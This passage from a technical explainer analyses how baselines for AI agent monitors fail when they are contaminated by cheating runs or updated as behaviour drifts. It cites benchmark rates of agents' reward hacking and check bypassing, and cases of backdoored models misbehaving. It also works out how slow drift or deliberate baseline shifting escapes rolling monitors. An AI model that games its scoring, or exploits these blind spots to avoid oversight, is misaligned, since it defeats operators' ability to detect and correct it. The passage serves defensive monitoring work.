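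If the operator used only the 950 clean runs, every new case of cheating would score higher than all of them. Its p-value would be 1/951, and the monitor would catch it.

With all 1,000 runs as the reference, the monitor flags a new run only if at most 19 reference scores are as high or higher, because (1 + 19)/1,001 is just under 2 percent. A new cheating run is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 51st when placed among the 50 cheating runs in the reference. The monitor flags it if it ranks in the top 20, so the detection rate is 20/51, or 39 percent. The monitor never flags an acceptable run, because at least 50 reference runs always score higher.

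The next table repeats the calculation for different amounts of cheating.

| Cheating runs among 1,000 | False-positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 100% |
| 20 | 0% | 95% |
| 50 | 0% | 39% |
| 100 | 0% | 20% |

A little contamination improves this monitor. With 10 cheating runs in the reference data, it raises half as many false alarms and still catches all the cheating. Once the cheating exceeds the 2 percent target, no false alarms remain, so further contamination can only reduce detections.

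The operator is unlikely to notice the loss. Suppose 5 percent of the next 10,000 runs again involve cheating. With a clean reference, the monitor raises 690 flags, 190 of them false alarms. With the contaminated reference, it raises about 196 flags, close to the planned 2 percent of runs, and all of them are correct. A reviewer who sees only flagged runs would probably prefer the second monitor, although it misses about 304 cases of cheating. Someone would have to read unflagged runs to find them.

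In practice, the scores of normal and anomalous data overlap, so the losses are less clear-cut. Bashari and colleagues tested nine datasets, six of which used CIFAR-10 photographs as the normal data. On those six, with a target false-positive rate of 1 percent, 5 percent contamination of the reference data lowered the average rate to 0.4 percent. A detector with a clean reference caught 1.96 times as many anomalies as one with 5 percent contamination, but only 1.17 times as many as one with 1 percent contamination.

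### Deleting or checking the suspicious examples

Deleting the reference cases with the highest scores can remove misbehaviour, but it can also raise the false-positive rate if the operator overestimates how much misbehaviour there is. In the idealised example, deleting exactly 50 runs works perfectly. If the operator expects 50 cheating runs and there are none, the same deletion removes the oddest acceptable runs. The monitor then flags new runs that resemble them, and the false-positive rate rises from 2.0 to 6.9 percent.

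Deleting the highest-scoring examples can fail even if the operator knows exactly how many bad ones there are, because some acceptable examples score higher than some bad ones. Bashari and colleagues compared deletion with Label-Trim, in which people check the highest-scoring examples and remove only the bad ones. The table gives their average results on the six image datasets, with 5 percent contamination and a target of 1 percent. The last column compares the number of anomalies detected with the number detected using the untreated reference.

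| Treatment of the reference data | False-positive rate | Relative detections |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 1.00 |
| Remove every anomaly (needs perfect labels) | 0.9% | 1.96 |
| Delete the highest-scoring 5% | 3.6% | 4.16 |
| Check the 50 highest scores | 0.8% | 1.79 |
| Check 50 at random and use only the good ones | 0% | 0 |

Deletion seems to detect the most misbehaviour, but it raises more than three times the permitted number of false alarms. An operator who can tolerate a false-alarm rate of 3.6 percent could have set that as the target.

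Checking 50 random examples gives a clean reference that is too small for a target of 1 percent, because the lowest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 2 percent. LCF's 80 examples were too few for the same reason. Checking the 50 most suspicious examples instead achieves far more.

Label-Trim doesn't need an estimate of the contamination, but the number of labels affects the result. In the example with 1,000 runs, checking the 20 highest scores would raise the detection rate from 39 to 76 percent, and checking 50 would raise it to 100 percent. The proof that false alarms stay close to the target covers checking 20 but not 50, because it requires at most α(n + 1) labels. In the experiments, false alarms also stayed under control when the number of labels exceeded that limit.

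A second limitation is that the detector selects which examples people check. When its training data are also contaminated, it ranks anomalies less accurately. As contamination grew, more anomalies went unchecked.

Some operators have both a small clean reference set and a large unchecked one. *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025) combines the two, and in tests on three datasets its detection rate was close to that achieved with a fully cleaned reference set.

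Other corrections rely on a limit that the operator sets in advance. *LLmFPCA-detect* (2025), a method for finding anomalies in texts collected over time, requires an upper bound on the number of contaminated reference entries. The operator has to justify this bound from knowledge of how the data were collected, for example through an audit. The paper warns that deleting high-scoring entries does not leave a clean reference, because the selection changes how the remaining entries compare with new cases.

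### Training around the contamination

Label-Trim repairs the threshold but leaves the anomaly score as it was. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data*, try to repair the score. Their method, LOE for short, trains a detector as follows:

1. Assume that some share of the training data, such as 10 percent, is anomalous.
2. Score every example with the current detector and label the most suspicious 10 percent as anomalies.
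3. Update the detector so that it gives lower scores to the presumed normal examples and higher scores to the presumed anomalies.
4. Repeat, choosing the suspects again each time.

Suspected anomalies therefore serve as examples of what to detect instead of being deleted. The table shows one detector's AUROC on two image datasets with 10 percent contamination.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | Pictures of clothes |
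|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 0.957 | 0.947 |
| Contaminated data, untreated | 0.913 | 0.850 |
| Contaminated data, suspects removed | 0.935 | 0.891 |
| Contaminated data, LOE | 0.949 | 0.929 |

These tests gave LOE the correct contamination rate. An operator would have to guess it, but a moderate error does little harm. On CIFAR-10, a guess that was off by 5 percentage points lowered AUROC by at most 1.4 points on a 100-point scale.

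Wrong labels are a greater danger. On surveillance video with 20 percent contamination, LOE reached an AUROC of only 0.596, compared with 0.760 for the same detector without LOE. It had probably labelled many ordinary frames as anomalies and then learned to flag similar ones. A softer version, which treats each suspected anomaly as half normal and half anomalous during training, reached 0.792. This version seems the better choice for an operator who can't check the labels.

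On some tabular datasets, LOE did better with contaminated data than with clean data because it could learn from the hidden anomalies. However, the researchers made the contaminating examples by adding noise to anomalies from the test set. Past misbehaviour will be less helpful if future misbehaviour looks different.

*IMPACT* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses the suspects differently, by estimating how the detector's errors on separate validation data would change if each training example had less weight. If the errors would fall, the method relabels the example as an anomaly. It doesn't require a guess at the contamination rate, but it does use ten labelled anomalies of each known kind. The main tests used time series with 2 percent contamination, and the paper reports that the method also outperformed its competitors at other rates.

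### Adding a second opinion

Many operators buy a monitor and can't retrain it. Patra and Ben Taieb designed their adjustment method, EPHAD, for this situation. It needs neither the training data nor an estimate of the contamination. Instead it adds a second source of evidence to the monitor's output:

adjusted normality score = original normality score + T(x)/β

T(x) is higher for cases that are normal according to the second source, and a smaller β gives that source more weight. For images, Patra and Ben Taieb used CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text. They gave it descriptions of normal and abnormal items, such as a cable with a "missing wire". The table shows AUROCs for three detectors trained with 10 percent contamination.

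| Images | Detector | Detector alone | CLIP alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PatchCore | 0.757 | 0.986 | 0.977 |
| Industrial parts (ViSA) | CFLOW | 0.757 | 0.745 | 0.785 |
| Industrial parts (RealIAD) | Reverse Distillation | 0.891 | 0.657 | 0.694 |

The combination beats both of its parts only in the second row. In the first, the improvement comes from CLIP, and CLIP alone would have done slightly better. In the third, adding weak evidence makes a good detector worse. Setting β automatically raised the last figure only to 0.728.

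EPHAD thus replaces an assumption about the amount of contamination with one about the quality of the evidence. The descriptions given to CLIP also specify what some defects look like, so this version loses part of the appeal of anomaly detection, which is supposed to work without a list of known defects. For an AI agent, the evidence might come from a language model judge that reads the transcript. This would help catch cheating that the judge recognises but that looks normal against the contaminated baseline.

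### Two models that misbehaved on ordinary requests

Reference data can be contaminated even if every request in it is harmless, because the model may respond badly to harmless requests. This happened with two of the 56 backdoored models in Min and colleagues' tests of LCF. The two models, one based on Llama-3-8B and one on Qwen2.5-14B, were supposed to insult the user only when a trigger appeared. According to the paper, the Llama-3 version "produces backdoor-like outputs on clean inputs", and the Qwen version failed in the same way, so LCF learned its baseline from activations that already resembled those of an attack.

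| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed, this version | 77.0% | 77.5% |
| False-positive rate, this version | 11.5% | 14.5% |
| Average attacks missed, leaving it out | 4.2% | 1.3% |
| Average attacks missed, including it | 9.4% | 6.8% |

The paper's headline averages exclude these two versions, but it also reports averages that include them. Both versions had false-positive rates slightly below the average for the other versions of the same model, so those rates did not indicate a problem.

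The trigger itself was not unusually hard to detect. LCF missed 7 percent of attacks of the same kind on Qwen2.5-7B and none on Gemma-2. On the Llama-3 version that LCF failed to protect, CleanGen let only 4 percent of attacks succeed. CleanGen compares the suspect model with a separate clean model, so its baseline didn't include the suspect model's faults.

In these two models, the scores of attacks and ordinary requests overlapped so much that no single layer had an AUROC above 0.67, so a different threshold would not have solved the problem. It would have in the example with 1,000 runs, where cheating always scored highest and only the threshold was wrong.

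Min and colleagues excluded the two versions because LCF assumes that a backdoor stays inactive on ordinary requests. Excluding them is a fair way to measure how LCF performs when that assumption holds. But LCF is meant for operators who don't know whether a model is compromised, so the averages that include all versions are closer to what they should expect. An operator might have noticed the fault by reading the models' answers to the 200 reference requests, but not by reading the requests alone.

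### How much cheating is in agents' logs?

Researchers who study contaminated reference data usually test anomaly rates between 0 and 20 percent. Patra and Ben Taieb cite an analysis of 57 image and text datasets in which the median anomaly rate was 5 percent. The rate in logs from AI agents can be lower than this or far higher.

The clearest recent example is *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 26 long engineering tasks. It examined 2,912 runs by 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. Language models read every run, and people checked each suspected exploit. They found attempts to exploit the scoring in 38 runs, or 1.3 percent. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest rate, at 5.3 percent.

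*SWE-Marathon* (2026), which covers 20 long software tasks, gives higher figures. Of 1,300 runs, 13.8 percent contained an action that looked like an exploit, and in 10.2 percent the agent submitted work that included a clear attempt to bypass the checks. The rate of such submissions ranged from zero for MiniMax-M2.7 and 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 26.0 percent for GPT-5.5. These figures are lower bounds because the audit could find only exploits that left a trace.

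Rates are higher still when shortcuts are easy to find. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and its judges classified the submitted solution as reward hacking in 57.1 percent of their decisions. The rate ranged from 16.3 to 82.5 percent across task families. In *BenchShield* (2026), 314 of 456 runs (69 percent) contained reward hacking, and 80 of those contained more than one episode.

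If new runs contain as much cheating as the reference data, a monitor set to flag 2 percent of the reference runs will flag about 2 percent of the new ones. Even if every flag is correct, the fraction of cheating runs it catches can be no more than 2 percent divided by the share of runs that involve cheating.

| Source of the reference runs | Share with cheating or an attempt | Highest possible detection rate |
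|---|---|---|
| OWE-Bench, all models | 1.3% | 100% |
| OWE-Bench, Gemini 4 Argon | 5.3% | 38% |
| SWE-Marathon, all models | 10.2% | 20% |
| SWE-Marathon, GPT-5.5 | 26.0% | 8% |
| BAITBENCH | 57.1% | 4% |
| BenchShield | 69% | 3% |

Benchmarks differ in their tasks and definitions of cheating, so comparing their results doesn't show whether newer models cheat less. *EvilGenie* ran models of different ages on the same problems and found no significant trend. It also found much more cheating on ambiguous problems. An operator therefore can't apply a published benchmark's rate to a company's own logs, where the instructions may be vaguer or the checks weaker.

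Keeping only successful runs in the baseline can help if the checks are hard to fool. In SWE-Marathon, the checks rejected all 132 submissions with a bypass, so a baseline of successful runs would contain none of the cheating that the audit found. In OWE-Bench, 8 of the 38 runs with an exploit attempt earned some credit before the researchers set their scores to zero. On METR's hardest tasks, 16 percent of the successful runs involved cheating.

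Checking the logs by hand is slow because cheating can take up very little of a run. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) introduces HackBench, a collection of 169 runs with reward hacking, 128 of which contain hacks that the researchers inserted. The median run is over a million characters long and has 264 commands, only one of which is a hack. Labelling 50 runs, the number that worked well for Label-Trim, could therefore require reading about 50 million characters.

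Scoring single commands instead of whole runs does not avoid the problem, because the false alarm rate has to fall along with the rate of misbehaviour. If 10 percent of runs each contain one bad command among 264, only about 0.04 percent of commands are bad. But to keep false alarms to about 2 percent of runs, the monitor can flag only about 0.008 percent of acceptable commands. The share of bad commands in the reference data is still five times the share the monitor can flag, so the highest possible detection rate is again about 20 percent.

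Operators could also produce a cleaner reference by telling agents not to cheat. In preliminary experiments for HackBench, agents rarely cheated when the instructions explicitly prohibited reward hacking. In BAITBENCH, a prompt about keeping the results valid reduced the cheating rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose by 8.3 points. The wording of the prompt and the planted shortcuts may both affect the result. Operators would still need to check a sample of the runs before treating them as clean.

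## What happens when the baseline is updated over time?

Even a carefully checked reference set goes out of date when a vendor releases a new model, customers start asking about a new product, or an agent gets access to another tool. An operator can keep the old examples as a frozen baseline or use a rolling baseline, which is continually re-estimated from recent behaviour. A frozen baseline tends to produce more and more false alarms. A rolling baseline produces fewer, but if an agent's behaviour worsens slowly enough, the baseline moves with it and the monitor never flags the change.

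### A slow change that raises no flag

A common kind of rolling baseline moves a fixed fraction of the way towards each day's behaviour:

new baseline = old baseline + a × (today's behaviour − old baseline)

The fraction a is the update weight. With a = 0.05, the baseline moves 5 percent of the way each day, and with a = 0 it does not move.

Suppose the behaviour changes by a steady amount d every day. Let g be the gap between today's behaviour and the baseline just before the update. The update closes a share a of the gap, and the next day's change adds d:

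next gap = (1 − a) × g + d

The gap stops growing once the update removes as much as the day's change adds. This happens when a × g = d, so the gap settles at g = d/a.

The customer-service agent normally opens about 10 customer records an hour, with a standard deviation of 2. Suppose its hourly rate rises by 0.2 each day, a tenth of a standard deviation, reaching 30 on day 100. With a = 0.05, the gap between its rate and the baseline settles at 0.1/0.05 = 2 standard deviations.

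| Day | Records an hour | Score, frozen baseline | Rolling baseline, records an hour | Score, rolling baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 1.0 | 10.4 | 0.8 |
| 30 | 16 | 3.0 | 12.9 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 20 | 5.0 | 16.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 30 | 10.0 | 26.0 | 2.0 |

With a threshold of three, the frozen monitor starts flagging the agent at about day 30. The rolling monitor never flags it, even though the behaviour has moved by ten standard deviations. In general, a rolling monitor misses any steady change slower than the threshold times *a*, here 0.15 standard deviations per day, however far the change goes.

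This calculation leaves out random variation, which would give the rolling monitor some chance of catching the drift. If each day's figure varied by one standard deviation around the trend, about 16 percent of days would exceed the threshold once the gap reached 2, and an operator might notice. But if the monitor also re-estimates the standard deviation from recent gaps, the drift inflates that estimate, much as contamination does in a fixed reference set. The estimate rises to about √(1² + 2²) = 2.2 times its original value, the typical score falls from 2 to 0.9, and the extra flags almost disappear.

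A sudden change is easier to catch. If the agent went from 10 records to 30 overnight, both monitors would give it a score of 10. But if nobody acted on the flags, the rolling monitor would stop raising them after 24 days. An operator can prevent this by leaving flagged days out of the update. This doesn't help with slow change, because no day is flagged.

### A harmless change that raises flags for weeks

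Now suppose the company splits each customer's record into a billing record and a support record, so the agent has to open 20 records an hour to do the same work. Every hour from then on scores 5 against the frozen baseline. Reviewers will soon get used to dismissing the alarm, and if they switch it off, the monitor can't detect browsing either.

The rolling monitor stops flagging the new routine after ten days. A smaller update weight would make it better at catching slow misbehaviour, but would also prolong the false alarms:

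| Update weight | Steady change the monitor misses, standard deviations a day | Days of false alarms after the records are split |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Up to 0.15 | 10 |
| 0.01 | Up to 0.03 | 51 |
| 0.005 | Up to 0.015 | 102 |
| 0 (frozen) | None | No end |

In each of the first three rows, the two figures multiply to about 1.5, so if the operator wants to catch changes that happen half as fast, false alarms will last twice as long. No update weight avoids this tradeoff, because the count of opened records is the same whether the agent is browsing or doing its job, and someone has to find out why the count changed.

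### The population stability index

Companies that run older kinds of machine-learning system, such as credit-scoring models, have long had to watch for drift. They usually compare recent data with either the training data or an earlier window of live data. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes the population stability index, or PSI, as the most widely used measure for this in credit scoring. It sorts cases into categories and compares the share in each:

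PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p/q)

Here q is a category's share in the baseline, p is its share in the recent data, and the sum is over all categories. The table shows a worked example for an agent's tool calls.

| Tool call | Baseline | Recent | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Edit a file | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Run a test | 15% | 18% | 0.005 |
| Send data outside the company | 5% | 12% | 0.061 |
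| Total | | | 0.089 |

By convention, a PSI below 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 a moderate change, and above 0.25 a significant change. This agent would count as little changed, even though the share of its calls that send data outside the company has more than doubled.

Ba (2026) points out in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* that these cutoffs have no statistical justification, because the PSI that chance alone produces depends on the number of cases and categories. If the baseline has n cases, the recent data have m, and nothing has changed, then PSI × nm/(n + m) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, whose shape here depends only on the number of categories. With four categories, this quantity exceeds 7.8 by chance only 5 percent of the time. In the example, 1,000 calls in each period would give 500 × 0.089 = 44.5, which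 is far too large to be chance. With 100 calls in each, it would be only 4.5, which could easily be chance.

The conventional cutoffs can also raise false alarms. With ten categories and 100 calls in each period, the same formula implies that, when nothing has changed, PSI will exceed 0.10 about 83 percent of the time and 0.25 about 19 percent.

The formula is also undefined when q is zero, as it is when an agent deletes a backup for the first time. Ba notes that companies respond by setting the term to zero or merging categories, either of which could remove the evidence an operator most wants to see. When some categories are small, Ba recommends the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which remains defined when a share is zero because it compares each distribution with the average of the two.

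The operator still has to choose which period to use as the baseline. Suppose the share of calls that send data outside the company rises by one percentage point a month, from 5 to 17 percent over a year. If calls are divided into only two categories, those that send data out and all others, the PSI between consecutive months never exceeds 0.002, but the PSI between the first month and the last is 0.16. An operator who compares each month only with the month before will therefore classify every month as "little change".

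### What official guidance and developers disclose

In their account of the NIST workshops, Rao and colleagues list detecting drift as a barrier to monitoring, but they don't recommend either kind of baseline. One participant asked, "How to detect when a model becomes stale?" Participants also found it hard to keep up with vendors' releases and to track performance over long periods. A frozen baseline needs replacing more often when vendors release models quickly, and slow drift is visible only in long records.

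Information about AI developers' own baselines is harder to find. Rao and colleagues discuss Clio, a tool that Anthropic uses to study patterns in conversations with its models, and mention some of its limits, such as its inability to establish what a user intended. But they don't say whether Clio compares conversations with a baseline, how often Anthropic would update one, or how large a deviation would prompt a review. Workshop participants also complained that "much relevant information is proprietary". Without such details, an outsider who hears that a developer's monitor found nothing unusual can't tell whether the model's behaviour stayed the same or changed along with the baseline.

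### Simulated agents that drift

Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, compared a frozen reference with a rolling one in small simulations. A script chose each of the agent's actions at random from six types. Fernandez built the frozen reference from 50 ordinary steps, then gradually changed the script in one of three ways:

- In tool drift, the share of safe actions fell from 75 to 15 percent, and the agent mostly wrote data and sent messages instead.
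- In delegation drift, the agent passed its work down longer chains of other agents.
- In context drift, safe actions fell to 20 percent and the riskiest ones rose from 5 to 20 percent.

No action broke a rule, so a rule-based monitor raised no alarms. The rolling monitor compared the agent's tool use over the latest 30 steps with its own history.

| Scenario | Frozen score, end | Rolling score, peak | Rolling score, end |
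|---|---|---|---|
| Tool drift | 0.217 | 0.388 | 0.270 |
| Delegation drift | 0.389 | 0.227 | 0.201 |
| Context drift | 0.213 | 0.334 | 0.295 |

Fernandez attributes the fall from the peak to the rolling reference adapting to the drift, and expects the score to approach zero in a long enough run. The derivation above predicts a similar loss of sensitivity. But the rolling score still ended above the frozen one in two of the three scenarios. Fernandez reports only the frozen score for the longer, 1,000-step runs.

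The two scores are also hard to compare because they measure different things. The rolling score uses only changes in tool use. The frozen score gives those changes a weight of 40 percent. The rest depends on a fixed list of how risky each action is and on the length of the delegation chain. The frozen monitor therefore did better on delegation drift mainly because the rolling monitor didn't record delegation. A fair test would give both monitors the same features and formula, and vary only whether the reference is updated.

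The delegation scenario provides a rough control for the rolling score because the agent's tool use stayed close to normal there. The score still ended at 0.201, so much of the 0.270 in the tool-drift scenario may be noise from using only 30 steps at a time.

The frozen monitor was also slow. Its score was already 0.154 during ordinary behaviour, but under tool drift it reached the threshold of 0.20 only at step 256 of 300. In the 1,000-step version, it crossed the threshold at step 794. If the drift was stretched to fill the longer run, as the later crossing suggests, both crossings came about four-fifths of the way through the change. A frozen baseline should behave this way because its score depends on how far behaviour has moved, not how fast.

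Fernandez repeated the test in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and detected the drift after an average of 126 steps. But a script replaced the language model in this test too, so the experiments don't show how real agents drift.

*Agent Drift* (2026) tries to estimate how soon drift appears, also by simulation. Its stability index fell below the cutoff after a median of 73 interactions. The index dropped by 0.08 points per 50 interactions at first and by 0.19 later. If real agents drifted this way, their gap from a rolling baseline would also more than double, because the gap is proportional to the speed of the drift. Late drift would then be easier to catch than steady drift, but nobody has yet confirmed these projections in deployed agents.

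### Language models that get worse during a conversation

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, studied real language models on a much shorter timescale. In 100-turn conversations, the models had to track something that kept changing, such as a budget or warehouse stock. When they could see the whole conversation, including their own earlier mistakes, their accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within twenty turns, although the questions did not get harder. Replacing the history with a correct summary of the current state kept accuracy 0.52 to 0.59 higher.

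Şenol then tested whether standard drift detectors could give early warning without access to the correct answers. The detectors tracked signals such as whether a model contradicted itself and whether its repeated answers agreed. None gave a reliable warning across models. As the answers got worse, the models' reasoning stayed fairly coherent and repeated attempts became more alike, because a model that has lost track of the stock can reason consistently from the wrong number.

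The main version of the monitor also averaged 20 turns at a time, so most of the decline had already happened by its first reading. A baseline taken from the start of each conversation would have included the decline. Şenol instead set the thresholds using separate conversations with no scheduled change, but a single 100-turn conversation still gave the detectors too little data to detect anything except a very large drop. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 12B, were also fairly old and small, so newer ones may not lose track as quickly.

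### Login patterns that persist

*From Noise to Signal* (Henshaw and Karmakar, 2026) tested a statistical detector from OpenSearch, a widely used search and monitoring platform, that compares login activity with what it has previously observed. The detector was given 75 scenarios based on logins to a test computer. It flagged 13 of the 51 suspicious scenarios, including three of the 20 closest to normal, and none of the 24 normal ones. The language model Llama 3.1 8B flagged 45 of the suspicious scenarios and two of the normal ones.

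Henshaw and Karmakar suggest that detectors of this kind lose sensitivity when suspicious behaviour persists and becomes part of the baseline. That is plausible, but they present it as background and did not vary how long the behaviour lasted. The 38 misses could equally have occurred because the login counts were never unusual enough to flag. The language model also had the advantage of a written description of each scenario and a list of seven warning signs, while the OpenSearch detector had only numerical features.

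### The same agents pass or fail

Whether a monitor reports drift also depends on how its operator estimates normal variation. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) shows this by simulating 17 agents at a financial institution, with each agent's written reasoning represented as a list of 128 numbers. For the most important agents, the baseline is the average of 500 validated runs, and the monitor measures the distance between that baseline and the average of the latest 100 runs.

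Two averages differ slightly even when nothing has changed, so the operator needs to know how large a difference is normal. One method splits the 500 validated runs into halves and compares their averages. Narayanan and Nagaraj found that a threshold set this way, with a target false-positive rate of 5 percent, flagged unchanged agents about 90 percent of the time. When they instead set the threshold by repeatedly drawing one sample of 500 and another of 100 from the validated runs, every unchanged agent passed.

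The half-split method fails because it compares averages of the wrong size. The expected squared distance between two averages is proportional to 1/n + 1/m:

| Comparison | 1/n + 1/m |
|---|---|
| Two halves of 250 runs | 0.008 |
| 500 validated runs and 100 recent ones | 0.012 |

Ordinary distances in live monitoring are therefore about 50 percent larger than the half-split distances. If the 128 numbers vary independently, that is enough to cause a false-positive rate of 90 percent. Random differences in so many numbers largely cancel out, so the squared distance typically varies by only about an eighth of its average. A threshold that 5 percent of the half-split distances exceed would be about 0.0096 on the scale of the table, and nearly all live distances would be above it.

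For the least important agents, the error went the other way, and the half-split threshold was too high, at 0.126 instead of about 0.052. These agents had only 50 validated runs, so each half contained 25 and the halves' averages were very noisy. The monitor raised only a minor warning for one agent that had drifted.

With the corrected thresholds, the monitor identified all seven drifted agents. This is weak evidence that it would find subtle drift, because the simulated change was large and put these agents at 3.3 to 8.3 times their thresholds. The vectors were also synthetic and independent of one another. Real runs from the same week may resemble each other, which would make normal variation between weeks larger than the estimate from repeated sampling.

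### Two baselines and cumulative sums

An operator can run frozen and rolling baselines together with few extra resources, and the combination of flags helps a reviewer decide what to look for. If both monitors flag the customer-service agent, something has changed recently. If only the frozen one does, the agent has either drifted slowly or settled into a new routine. The reviewer still has to find out which, but only once, instead of dismissing the same alarm every day.

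A slow rolling baseline gives weaker protection than the frozen one. With an update weight of 0.005, the monitor would catch the agent's drift on day 33, almost as soon as it would with the frozen baseline. But it would miss a drift of 0.01 standard deviations a day, which adds up to 3.65 standard deviations in a year.

A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, looks for small deviations that persist. Each day it adds the amount by which the score exceeds an allowance, and never lets the total fall below zero:

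new total = max(0, old total + today's score − allowance)

The monitor raises a flag when the total exceeds a limit. With an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 5, an agent that scores a steady 1 adds 0.5 a day and triggers a flag on day 11. An ordinary threshold of three would never catch it. For the example agent that opens more records each day, CUSUM would raise a flag on day 15 with the frozen baseline and on day 18 with the rolling one.

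Combining CUSUM with a rolling baseline therefore reduces the blind spot considerably, but still misses some very slow changes. The monitor detects a steady change only if the gap d/a exceeds the allowance, so with a = 0.05 it misses any steady change slower than 0.025 standard deviations a day. At that speed, the agent would take 400 days to reach 30 records an hour. Harmless changes also accumulate, and CUSUM can't distinguish them from misbehaviour.

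Such tests have done poorly in experiments. CUSUM was among the detectors that failed to give Şenol reliable warnings. *AdaptLSTM* (2026), a study of forecasting demand for cloud computing, tried a similar cumulative-sum test and two other standard detectors as triggers for updating a forecasting model. None did better than never updating the model, even when the drift was gradual. Updating on a fixed schedule, every five or eight steps, reduced the average error from about 0.177 to between 0.166 and 0.169. But updating a safety monitor that often would make it more likely to absorb slow misbehaviour into its baseline.

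### Updates that people approve

Another compromise is to freeze the baseline until a person approves a change. *Nautilus Compass* (2026), which detects drift in agents by comparing prompts with reference examples, lets users mark each alert as correct or false. It uses these labels to propose new reference examples, then runs the same evaluation with the old and new sets to catch updates that would make detection worse. This should work well for reducing false alarms, but it is less useful against slow drift, because users label only alerts and slow drift may not produce any.

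Approval can also fail when the baseline changes in small steps. If the customer-service agent's baseline rises by six records an hour each month, each proposal may look reasonable compared with the last one. A reviewer should therefore also compare every proposal with the original baseline and ask what work explains the whole difference.

Reviewers also need to read enough examples. Narayanan and Nagaraj would require people to check at least a tenth of the runs in a new baseline, so at least 50 out of 500. If 5 percent of the runs contain misbehaviour, a random sample of 50 will include at least one bad run about 92 percent of the time. If 1 percent do, the chance falls to about 40 percent. To avoid shutting down agents over false alarms, Narayanan and Nagaraj would also send moderate deviations to a reviewer and take an agent out of service only for large or persistent ones.

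If the reference is a language model judge, the judge can drift too. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes having the judge periodically rescore a fixed set of human-labeled examples. Because the examples never change, any lasting change in their scores must come from the judge, not the system it monitors. Someone who understands how a monitor updates could also shift its baseline deliberately, which is another reason to keep a fixed reference outside the system's control.

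### A new baseline for each model release

A new model may word its reasoning differently or use different tools for the same task, so an old baseline can produce false alarms from the first day. Narayanan and Nagaraj recommend suspending the agent whenever its underlying model changes, discarding the old baseline, and building and checking a new one before restarting the agent. This is safe but disruptive, particularly when the vendor sets the release dates.

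Recalibrating the baseline on a new model also hides any change for the worse. If the new model sends customer data to outside services more often than the old one did, the increase will count as normal under a baseline built from the new model's runs. The operator should therefore compare the two models on the same tasks before discarding the old model or its baseline.

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) review several ways to manage such changes. One is to run the system repeatedly on the same task, with the same model, tools and memory, to measure how much its behaviour varies before looking for drift. Another is to agree in advance on a limited range of permitted modifications, so that only changes outside it require a full new assessment.

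Another approach is to keep a frozen twin, a copy of the agent as it was when approved, and regularly give it a sample of the live agent's inputs. Comparing the two partly solves the problem of harmless changes in the work. If a company splits each customer record in two, both agents have to open twice as many records, so the difference between them stays small. If the live agent has picked up a bad habit from its accumulated memory, only it opens the extra records.

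The twin can't reveal faults that were present at approval. It needs a safe copy of the tools so that it doesn't send every email twice. It also becomes less informative as the live system receives legitimate updates, and the operator can no longer run it if the vendor withdraws the old model. Richard and colleagues present the twin as a candidate method and report no test of how much drift it would catch.

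## How can one find and cover what a baseline misses?

An operator who has chosen a baseline and an update schedule still doesn't know how much misbehaviour the monitor misses. AUROC, the score researchers publish most often, is a poor guide to this because it averages the detection rate over every false-positive rate from 0 to 100 percent. That includes rates no operator would tolerate, such as flagging half of all acceptable behaviour.

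Suppose half of an agent's misbehaviour leaves an unmistakable trace and the other half looks completely ordinary. Monitor A scores every case with the trace above all acceptable actions and ranks the other half of the misbehaviour at random among them, so its AUROC is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Monitor B has an AUROC of 0.95, and its scores for acceptable and bad actions follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width. At a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent, A catches 50 percent of the misbehaviour and B catches about 8 percent.

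An AUROC also measures only how well a detector separates one particular set of acceptable examples from one particular set of bad ones. T3, the detector trained on safe text, scored above 0.99 on some datasets and 0.58 on another.

### When one action in 10,000 is bad

Low false-positive rates matter because misbehaviour is usually rare. If an agent takes a million actions and 100 are bad, a monitor with a 90 percent detection rate and a 1 percent false-positive rate would flag about 90 of the bad actions and about 10,000 harmless ones.

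| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bad actions | 100 | 90 |
| Acceptable actions | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Fewer than 1 percent of the flags are correct. At a minute per flag, a reviewer would spend about 168 hours finding 90 bad actions. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.009 percent. A test on 1,000 acceptable actions can't confirm a rate that low, because the test would probably produce no false alarms even if the true rate were five times as high.

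### Changing the baseline and planting misbehaviour

An easy first step is to score the same behaviour against different baselines and list the verdicts that change. For example, the operator might score 10,000 recent sessions against the agent's own past and then against its peers. The operator needs to set the threshold separately for each baseline so that both flag the same share of sessions, say 1 percent. Otherwise some verdicts will change only because one baseline flags more sessions.

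Suppose each version flags 100 sessions and they agree on 60. Whether the other 80 are flagged depends on the choice of baseline, so someone should read them. They would include sessions from Priya and Tom, the accountants who looked normal against one baseline and extreme against the other. This list of 80 doesn't show which baseline was right, and it leaves out anything that looks normal against both.

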